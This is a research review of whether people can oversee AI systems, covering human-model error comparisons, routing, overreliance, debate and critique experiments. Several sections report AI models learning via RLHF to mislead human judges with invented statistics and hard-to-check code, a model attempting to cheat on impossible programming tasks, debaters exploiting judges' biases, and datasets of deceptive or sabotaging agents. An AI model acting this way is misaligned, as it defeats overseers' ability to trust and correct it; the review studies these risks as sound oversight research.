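Suppose an agent that approves expenses starts paying some claims twice. An AI assistant varies the amount, currency and wording of hundreds of test claims without finding the cause. An accountant remembers that the company recently merged two supplier lists and suggests testing a supplier who was on both. The accountant may be no better than the assistant at designing experiments, but knows something the assistant doesn't. Giving the assistant a record of the company's recent changes might remove that advantage.

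Overseers can also improve a model's investigation without being better experimenters than the model. They can ask it to list several explanations, including combinations of causes, to run a test that could disprove the explanation it favours, and to repeat any surprising result before acting on it. It is unclear how much this would help in diagnosing a faulty AI system, because none of these studies compared people and models on that task.

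## Which model errors do people still catch, and does combining judgements help?

The accountant in the expenses example found the fault by knowing something the assistant didn't. On some tasks, people can catch a model's errors without special knowledge, just by looking.

### Counting, tracing and comparing

In 2026, people's clearest remaining lead over models was in visual perception. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of 85 picture questions that are hard to answer at a glance. Some ask for a count, such as the number of closed loops in a tangle of rope. Others require following a path through a hedge maze or comparing shapes in different parts of the picture. A program drew each puzzle, so the researchers knew the right answer, and an image generator then made the drawing look like a photograph.

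| July 2026 | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 96.1% | 34 seconds |
| GPT-5.5, the best model without tools | 10.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 without tools | 3.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5, writing and running its own code | 50.6% | 14 minutes |

Three people is a very small sample, but each scored at least 94%, so unusual participants probably don't explain a gap this large. Their scores also suggest that the image generator rarely made a puzzle unsolvable.

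The scoring was strict, since a count of 11 loops instead of 12 earned nothing, but many of the errors were more serious than that. The models left out a larger share of the items when there were more to count. When they listed labels along a line, they usually went wrong at the first or second one. On two of the comparison tasks, GPT-5.5 at its three highest reasoning settings missed every real difference and nearly always answered that there were none. An overseer who used it to compare this month's scans with last month's might never learn that anything had changed.

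More reasoning helped little. Going from no reasoning to the highest setting raised GPT-5.5's score from 2.4% to 10.6%, but made each question cost nearly a hundred times as much. Writing code helped more, especially for comparing shapes, but the models often failed to notice when their code was wrong. In one maze, an agent's program classified a shadowed hedge as open path. The agent drew the resulting route over the picture and submitted it, although a person looking at the drawing could have seen the mistake at once.

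These models are older than the best ones of November 2026, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within months. The July gap is therefore a poor guide to how long the lead will last.

An earlier benchmark, *KiVA* (2025) by Eunice Yiu and colleagues, compared models with adults and with children aged three to five. Participants saw an everyday object change, for example by turning round or doubling in number. They had to say what kind of change it was, describe it exactly, and apply it to another object. Models such as GPT-4V could usually name the kind of change, but even the children did much better than them at the other two steps. The models did worse on number, rotation and reflection than on colour and size. The models tested are now about two years old, so the study is better evidence of where models were weak than of how large the weakness is today.

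An advantage in perception helps human overseers when the evidence is a picture. Suppose an agent inspects photographs of server racks and reports which cable goes into which port. A person can trace one cable in half a minute and see whether the report is right. But if the agent handles 10,000 photographs and misreads 3% of them, it makes 300 mistakes. Almost anyone could spot these mistakes, but no one has time to look at every photograph, so the overseer still has to know which ones to check.

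### Opportunity and risk

Much of what overseers judge is text, which the average person often judges less well than a good model does. How much people can add on text depends on the share of questions that they get right and the model gets wrong, which Shi and colleagues call the opportunity. The risk is the share that the model gets right and people get wrong.

They measured both on 3,957 questions from eight safety-related datasets. Typical questions were whether a household robot should carry out a request and whether an AI assistant was lying. Three paid online raters answered each question without AI help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The figures below compare these answers with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

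| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The 78.0% for a perfect choice, mentioned earlier, is the model's 65.3% plus the 12.7% that people could correct. For any real way of choosing,

combined accuracy = model's accuracy + model errors corrected − right answers overruled

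Always siding with people corrects 12.7% and overrules 15.5%, which brings the score down to 62.5%.

If people's errors were unrelated to the model's, people would have been right on 62.5% of the questions the model got wrong, and the opportunity would have been 21.7%. They were right on only 36.7% of those questions, because questions that are hard for a model also tend to be hard for people.

Part of the 12.7% is probably luck. About half of the questions offer only two answers, and on those a coin toss would be right for half of the model's mistakes. A perfect chooser gets credit for lucky guesses, but no real overseer could tell which guesses were lucky.

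The choice of datasets also affects how many errors people can correct. To leave room for improvement, Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a test model scored below 70%. They rejected one about finding backdoors in code because the model already got 95.8% right, so people could have corrected at most 4.2% of the answers. However, the raters were not specialists, and experts might have corrected more errors than they did.

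### How much combining gained

Two earlier studies asked the same question, but Rishub Jain helped lead all three, so they are not fully independent. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports on fact-checking at Google DeepMind. People and an AI system with a search engine judged whether 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate, and trained fact-checkers supplied the answer key. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions about facts, science, logic, long stories and deceptive assistants.

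All three studies tried routing, which uses a rule to choose between the human's answer and the model's for each item. The table shows results with unaided people. Where several people rated an item, the results use their most common answer.

| | Fact-checking | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Items | 1,918 | 952 | 3,163 |
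| People alone | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| Model alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| Best routing | 89.3% | 69.3% | About 68% |
| Perfect choice | – | About 78% | 79.1% |

Shi and colleagues set aside some of their items to tune the routing rules, so the last column differs slightly from the figures above.

Routing worked best in fact-checking. The AI checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed. The researchers accepted its verdict when confidence was above 62% and used the human verdict otherwise. On the 280 sentences routed to people, human verdicts were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker. These were about 15% of all sentences, so the 10.8-point difference raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

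The other two studies found much less. Xu and colleagues' 0.4-point gain is about four questions out of 952, which could easily be chance, and their routing rules used the model's answer at least 93% of the time. In Shi and colleagues' study, routing gained about one of the twelve points available with Sonnet. They also tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing. For each combination they picked the rule that did best on the test questions, which inflates the result, but the average was still 0.3 points worse than using only the human or only the model, whichever was better.

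### The errors people caught

Both groups of researchers read the disagreements to see what kinds of questions people got right. In the table, "48 to 2" means that people were right in 48 disagreements of that kind and the model was right in 2.

| Task | Where people did better | Where the model did better |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts (Xu and colleagues) | Questions that one search can answer | Questions that link several facts |
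| Judging a tutor that may have a hidden aim (Xu and colleagues) | Attempts to get a researcher's email address | Suspicious links and code |
| Judging an office agent that may be sabotaging its work (Xu and colleagues) | Familiar kinds of fraud, inappropriate emails | Wrong amounts hidden in routine work |
| Deciding what a household robot should do (Shi and colleagues) | Unsafe requests, 48 to 2 | Safe requests, 15 to 1 |
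| Judging whether a trading agent's report is deceptive (Shi and colleagues) | Honest reports, 31 to 2 | Deceptive reports, 4 to 0 |
| Guessing which of two replies a user preferred (Shi and colleagues) | Nearly identical replies, 42 to 25 | Other pairs, 75 to 28 |

These patterns fit the idea that people recognise manipulation and fraud because they know them from everyday life, while models are better at comparing many small actions with a specification. A person may notice that a tutor keeps steering the conversation towards somebody's email address, but is less likely to notice that the ninth of 14 payments is too large.

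Some of the differences may only reflect how strict each judge was. People turned down more robot requests than Sonnet, so they caught more unsafe ones but also refused more safe ones. They were more lenient with the trading reports, so they cleared more honest reports but missed some deceptive ones. A developer might get part of the same benefit by telling Sonnet to be stricter with robot requests and more lenient with trading reports. Strictness doesn't explain everything, though, because people caught more unsafe requests than Gemini 3 Flash (20 to 8) and did almost as well on safe ones (13 to 14).

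Other apparent human strengths may come from the format of the questions. In one dataset about cultures around the world, raters marked each of four answers as true or false. When Sonnet marked several answers as true, people were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. But 93% of these questions had exactly one true answer, so a rater who assumed there was only one would often have been right without knowing much about the culture.

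The patterns also didn't carry over well from one study to the next. Shi and colleagues turned the findings of Xu and colleagues into written instructions and had GPT-5.4-mini decide from the question alone whether to trust a person or itself. Averaged over the eight datasets, this did about one point worse than using the model for everything, a difference that could be due to chance. It helped with judging whether assistants were lying but hurt on cultural questions. An overseer could use a list of these patterns to decide where to look first, but would have to check it again for each new task and model.

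### Why confidence finds so few of them

Routing by confidence assumes that people do better than the model on questions where the model's confidence is low. They did in fact-checking, but elsewhere these questions were often hard for both people and the model. If a model is right on 50 of its 100 least confident answers and people are right on 48 of them, handing these questions to people loses two correct answers, even though the model's low confidence was justified.

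Inconsistency in a model's answers can also mean different things on different tasks. Shi and colleagues asked Sonnet each question five times and looked at cases where at most three answers agreed. When people and Sonnet disagreed in these cases, people were right more often on cultural questions (33 to 17), but Sonnet was right more often on reasoning puzzles (17 to 11).

Confident errors are even harder to correct. On 39 of the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet accepted the request all five times, while all three people correctly refused it. Both sides were equally consistent, and the rule resolved ties in the model's favour, so it discarded all 39 corrections. An overseer would particularly want to catch these mistakes, but could not have identified them from the model's confidence.

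One way to judge a confidence score is to measure how often it is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. For a useless score, this happens half the time. The figure was 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence and 64% for agreement among the human raters. On the deception tasks used by Xu and colleagues, it was close to 50% for every measure of GPT-5-mini's confidence.

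Adjusting the model's confidence scores doesn't solve this. If a model is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, developers can relabel 90% as 70%. The new score is more accurate, but right and wrong answers that had the same score before still have the same score. Shi and colleagues also trained small networks to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right. These networks did well on some datasets, but none consistently beat the model or the people, whichever was better.

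### Would a second model do as well?

A second model would be a much cheaper way to find different errors than three people, but in a comparison by Shi and colleagues, the errors of two models overlapped more than those of a model and people. They measured overlap with a correlation that is 1 when two judges are right and wrong on exactly the same questions and 0 when their errors are unrelated. The correlation was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 for a model and people.

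In principle, people were more useful partners for Sonnet than Gemini was. If the better answer were always chosen, combining Sonnet with people would be right 79.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet and Gemini. People were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. On all eight, they got some questions right that both models missed.

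Language models learn from much of the same text, which could explain why they make similar mistakes, though the study didn't test this. Some of the difference may also be noise, because a judge who often guesses will make errors that correlate only weakly with anyone else's. The comparison also covers just one pair of models, and models with different training or access to different evidence might differ more. Still, an overseer who replaced people with a second model would lose some corrections that the model could not supply.

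### What happens when people see the model's answer

Giving struggling raters AI help seems natural, but it risks overreliance, where raters accept a model's answer when their own judgement would have been better.

Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument. They randomized the order and hid the model's confidence, hoping that raters would weigh the arguments for themselves. The raters' overall accuracy barely changed (62.5% to 61.7%), but their accuracy on questions that Sonnet had answered wrongly fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The share of all questions that raters got right and Sonnet got wrong therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7% (20.6% of 34.7%). Even a perfect method of choosing between the rater's answer and Sonnet's would now score only about 72%.

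In one case, a user asked an assistant how their demographic group affected the risk of an eating disorder. The assistant's answer only made sense if the user was male. When the user asked what gender the assistant thought they were, it replied that it had no information about this. The answer key lists the reply as deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet suggested an argument for each side but favoured the view that the reply was truthful. Two of the three raters who saw these suggestions also judged it truthful.

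When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the lie-detection questions and 16% of the time on the questions about which reply a user preferred.

The table compares this with other kinds of help. It shows how people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the model was right and when it was wrong. The studies used different questions and models, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

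| What people saw | When the model was wrong | When the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three suggested answers (Shi and colleagues) | −16.1 | +7.3 |
| Smaller questions, most already answered (Shi and colleagues) | −14.4 | +11.5 |
| Two suggested answers (Xu and colleagues) | +5.3 | +17.4 |
| Smaller questions, some left to people (Xu and colleagues) | +1.2 | −7.7 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict (fact-checking) | Clearly worse | About +15 |
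| Evidence only (fact-checking) | +2.5 | +8.0 |

The first two rows may exaggerate the harm. As far as the records show, raters were not randomly assigned to the different kinds of help. On two datasets, the assistant that made the suggestions could not use a search engine, although the version of the model in the comparison could. On questions that required a search, suggestions lowered raters' accuracy by 26 points, probably in part because the suggestions were worse.

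Xu and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem. They offered help only on questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure. Seeing two suggested answers clearly helped people when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was small and could be chance, and 61% of responses still adopted a suggestion.

### Splitting the question up

Another approach, similar to iterated amplification, gives people only the parts of a question that are difficult for the model. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to people. It then combined the replies into a final answer.

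On the low-confidence questions, this helped when each part could be looked up separately. Accuracy on fact-finding questions rose from 45% to 55%, though there were only 20 of them. On 12 graduate-level science questions, the number of correct answers fell from six to one. Sometimes the model was confidently wrong about every part, and no one checked how the parts fitted together.

Every answer to the 17 questions about deceptive assistants was wrong. In one transcript, a tutor chatted about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the transcript into ten questions about weeds, plants and keeping cats away. None of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the person answering had no chance to report it.

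Shi and colleagues changed the method so that the model had to state the overall aim and explain how each part served it. This raised people's overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, but they still corrected fewer of the model's mistakes. On the cultural questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. The change may have made oversight worse despite the higher overall accuracy, because the raters became more accurate mainly by agreeing with the model when it was right.

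### Showing evidence without a verdict

The fact-checking study had the best results with assistance. In one experiment, people saw the AI checker's search results and the quotations it selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, average individual accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%. The assistance improved accuracy when the checker's verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. A quotation can help someone even if the system that found it drew the wrong conclusion.

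Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped more when the checker was right, but misled people when it was wrong. Warnings that the information might be misleading didn't prevent this. In another experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but they relied on wrong verdicts just as much as without the bonus.

The researchers then collected more ratings with evidence only and used the most common answer for each sentence. Combining these answers with routing gave the right result on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 89.3% for routing with unaided people and 87.7% for the checker alone. However, many of these raters could have taken part in earlier rounds, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

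Later results make this more likely. When the researchers repeated the experiment with more practised raters, unaided individuals got 82.7% of all sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing with unaided people then reached 90.3%. Showing evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing it with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate. Help that suits beginners can hinder practised raters, so developers would need to keep testing it as their raters improve.

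### Judging first

People could also give their own answer before seeing the model's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before accepting advice, such as by deciding first, reduced overreliance compared with explaining the advice. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. None of the three studies here tested this approach, though Shi and colleagues recommend trying it.

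Having reviewers judge before they see the model's argument also preserves the independent answer that routing needs. Suppose a reviewer finds an agent's payment suspicious, then reads the model's argument that it is routine and changes their mind. If the company records only the final verdict, the reviewer and the model will seem to have agreed from the start. If it records both verdicts, it can later check which of the disputed payments were fraudulent and learn when to trust this reviewer over the model. This takes time and works only where the correct answer eventually becomes known.

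## Can people judge answers they could not have produced?

A reviewer who gives a verdict before seeing the model's argument has to work out the answer alone. Critiques and debate are meant for questions too hard for reviewers to solve alone, and rely instead on reviewers' ability to check an answer. Since 2022, researchers have tested this ability in more than a thousand people, with mixed results.

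### Arguments that made no difference

Such a test needs questions that the judge can't answer but someone else can. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) uses questions from QuALITY, the collection of long stories used in the first sandwiching experiment. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, and each picked up to three passages as evidence. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers.

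Workers who had only the story were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. They were right 72% to 74% of the time when they also had the selected passages. Adding the arguments lowered this to 68% to 72%. In a later survey, almost a quarter of the workers who replied said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in them. The group therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). It gave judges five minutes and kept only the better-performing half of those who tried out. These judges were right 74.8% of the time without any arguments and 72.2% after reading both rounds, a difference that could be due to chance.

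### Hiding the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop.

For comparison, the judge sometimes faced a single adviser, a setup called consultancy, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, usually because the judge never got them to reveal the key passage.

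When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted the story less than half as much as people did and often repeated quotations. It was also bad at lying. Judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), perhaps because they could tell it was lying. Overseers can't count on a more capable model lying as badly.

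*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) improved the model debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy picked the most persuasive. People were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with an adviser, and 88% with a debate. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, about two-thirds of the total, were right 94% of the time.

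Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. This is surprising because people learned more about blicket machines when they chose their own tests. A judge who has never seen the story may not know what to ask.

### Judging without a text to quote

Most real disputes can't be settled by checking a short text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether home-made cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical ones. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o, which could cite scientific sources.

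Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, which uses a single adviser, lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views ended up 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. For sceptics the gap was 4.7 points and could be due to chance. When the adviser in consultancy wrongly contradicted judges who had started out right, only 49% of them still gave the right answer at the end.

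*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The debates were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

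| Study | Debaters | Without help | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

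In the last two rows, "without help" means the debate group's answers before the debate. The gain in the last row is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people answering correctly, and 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about one time in eleven. This group also started unusually low, while the consultancy group started at 51%, so part of the rise may be luck evening out.

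Pooling verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from what the judges could check. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges could look at the story themselves, so the arguments added little. In the next two studies, judges knew nothing about the story and learned something from every genuine quotation. In the study by Khan and colleagues, even an adviser who lied half the time raised accuracy by 18 points, and adding an opponent raised it by ten more. Khan and colleagues think their results depend on the verified quotations, because without them a debater could invent a different story and the judge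 could not find out. The people who judged mirror life were in roughly the same position as a judge without verified quotations.

The debaters' skill matters too. Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates partly to an honest debater who failed to use important evidence. Better debaters would make this mistake less often, but they would also lie better. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and a better debater may not be able to fix that.

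The title of the study by Carro and colleagues refers to how much people improved, not to whether they judged better than models. GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time before any debate and 90% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which was still far above the human judges. The comparison puts people at a disadvantage, because the study used topics that most people don't know but that the models had probably read about in training. Rahman and colleagues also found that models told to imitate their human judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people. Debate doesn't require people to be better judges than models, but a developer would need a reason other than accuracy to prefer the human verdict.

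### Style that sways the judge

If judges respond to how an argument sounds, a debater can win without being right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. Two models each accused a different suspect, one of whom was guilty, and had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches so that they were longer, added jargon, used logical fallacies or kept returning to facts from the opening. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

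The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which of the four styles worked. Only 30% of those asked could identify the side the researchers had altered, and these people chose that side less often than the others did (48% versus 63%).

The researchers had kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure how much jargon or padding sways people in general. But a system trained to win debates would also keep whatever swayed its judges, so the selection is fairly close to what safety researchers worry about.

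Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the truthful side always went first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories may explain some of the gap. Overall, the judges were right only about half the time. Those who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. This fits the results with verified quotations, although more careful readers may simply have been more likely to mention physical evidence.

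### Critics that find the flaw

A critique gives a person a single claim to check instead of a whole exchange. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code. CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did. The contractors took a median of 50 minutes per task and knew Python, but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge a program required. They were representative of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, not the best reviewers OpenAI could have found.

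AI critics are now clearly better than people at finding inserted bugs. But critique schemes need someone who can tell a real bug from an invented one, and the critics did invent some. Teams of a contractor and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This is some of the best evidence that people can usefully check a claim they would not have come up with. However, code suits human checkers because they can often run a program to see whether an alleged bug is real.

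### Training against human approval

In most of these experiments, nobody had trained the system on the verdicts of people like the judges. To study what such training might do, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about stories and to write programs. For the stories, they used one reward model that imitated people's verdicts on this task and another that imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people who check code tend to write a few simple tests.

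Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from verdicts on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

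After training, the models' answers were hardly more accurate, but people approved of them more often. The models supported wrong answers with invented statistics or carefully chosen quotations. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test a judge wrote. Judges spent slightly longer on these programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, people missed the models' remaining mistakes far less often.

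These numbers need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the original study's code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they could not reproduce the effect. They don't dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but the study no longer provides good evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

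Training a model to persuade may reward different behavior when the model has an opponent. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as advisers arguing unopposed became more persuasive. A persuasive debater was better at defending the truth than a falsehood, while an adviser gained more from practice at lying. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters against copies of themselves also made judges more accurate.

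The judges in both of those comparisons were models. Carro and colleagues also describe a 2026 study in which training debaters against a weaker model improved that model's accuracy on mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit its weaknesses. We don't yet know how debaters would behave after long training against people, but the detective stories suggest they would find weaknesses to exploit.

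### Whom do children believe?

Judges who can't follow an argument may still know whether the speaker has been right before. Children start to use this evidence at about age three. In *Trust in Testimony* (2004), Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris introduced three- and four-year-olds to two people. One named familiar objects correctly, while the other made mistakes, such as calling a ball a shoe. The two then gave different names to objects the children had never seen. Children who could consistently say which person had been right or wrong tended to accept the accurate person's new names. The rest trusted both people about equally.

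In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (2007), Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues compared pairs of people who differed in how often they were right: 100% against 0%, 100% against 25%, 75% against 0%, and 75% against 25%. Four-year-olds trusted the more accurate person in every comparison. Three-year-olds did so only if that person had never made a mistake, so they seemed to react to a single error without keeping count.

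Dan Sperber and colleagues named such habits in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), arguing that people have a range of mental abilities that protect them from being misinformed. People use some of these abilities to judge whether a speaker is ignorant or dishonest, and others to check the message against what they already believe. Adult judges in the debate experiments did both. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges usually decided against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. Checking a message against existing beliefs helps less when those beliefs are wrong, as many were in the studies of COVID-19 and new technology.

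An overseer could treat a model as the children treated the two speakers, by checking its answers in a familiar field and trusting the rest accordingly. This works for children because someone who misnames a ball will probably misname other things too. But a model's accuracy in one field may not predict its accuracy in another. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and the overseer knows the answers to 200 of them. The model gets 198 of these right, but only 600 of the other 800. Based on the 99% record, the overseer expects about eight mistakes in the remaining answers, but there are 200.

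Training on human feedback could produce this pattern, because people can correct only the mistakes they notice. A model might also behave better when it can tell that someone will check its answer. Overseers can make this less likely by hiding which answers they can check, but that doesn't help if the questions they can check are easier. As far as the children could tell, the speakers were also not trying to earn their trust.

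### Research that nobody can mark

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* applies this concern to safety research done by AI agents. Suppose a developer has its agents study whether the next, more capable model is safe to release, and they produce an overall assessment of how likely that model is to be scheming. Some of the tasks involved, such as writing the code for an experiment, have clear standards. Others do not, and people are systematically bad at judging some of these. One example is deciding how well a laboratory test of honesty predicts a model's behaviour after release.

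The argument holds even if the agents are honest. If people reward research that looks right to them, the errors that survive will mostly be ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to looking for, because no human researcher would make them. Agents can produce far more work than people have time to read, and eventually their arguments may be too difficult for anyone to follow.

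Human researchers make undetected mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But a developer that releases a powerful model after wrongly concluding it is safe may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

The paper cites tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, as evidence that models already produce misleading work. The testers caught these attempts, so the results don't show that reviewers will miss such errors. The experiments with human judges come closer to showing this, because people often did little better than chance when they had nothing solid to check.

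### Can smaller questions solve the problem?

The usual reply is that people don't have to judge the whole assessment, because debate or another oversight scheme can break it into smaller questions that they can answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* accepts that this could help if the smaller questions really are easier. A person can confirm that an experiment used the intended model, much as a judge can confirm a quotation. But another of the smaller questions will be how relevant that experiment is to the next model, which may be as hard to judge as the original question. Splitting can also hide the problem, as it did when a model turned a suspicious tutor's conversation into questions about gardening.

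Even if people answer every small question correctly, someone has to combine the answers. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the next model is scheming, and ten studies each favour the opposite conclusion by 3 to 1. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 236,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave. If that assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the studies provide no evidence when it is, the chance of scheming is still about 2% (10% of 20%). These numbers are invented, but the paper argues that existing oversight schemes have no good way to handle such shared assumptions.

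Repeated checks by people help less when the same misunderstanding affects each one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees that depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are at most 20% and 10%, a false claim gets past one round at most 30% of the time and past four independent rounds less than 1% of the time. If the same misunderstanding spoils every round, the figure stays at 30%.

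To use such a guarantee, a developer has to know the two rates, and nobody has measured them for judgements about AI safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests that researchers could start with finished research projects whose results are too recent to be in a model's training data. Another option is to give non-experts work that experts can mark, as in sandwiching. Researchers could also have one group of agents hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many a second group finds with human help.

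## How long can each human contribution last?

How long people stay useful in oversight depends on what they contribute. A better model can catch up with people at tasks they used to do better, but it can't by itself make their values the wrong thing to aim for. Even if researchers measured how often reviewers miss errors, the figure would go out of date once a new model argued better or made different mistakes.

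### Leads

Humans lose their lead on a task when a model does it as well as they do. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, this took about six months in 2026. On MMLU, the exam questions from the first sandwiching experiment, it took about five years. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 by 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The last score is level with the estimate for human experts. Scores can't rise much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

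A model's low score on a task is a poor guide to how long the human contribution will last. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it completes the task 11% of the time, and at 95% it does so 60% of the time. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like almost no progress and then a sudden jump to anyone who tracks only the final score.

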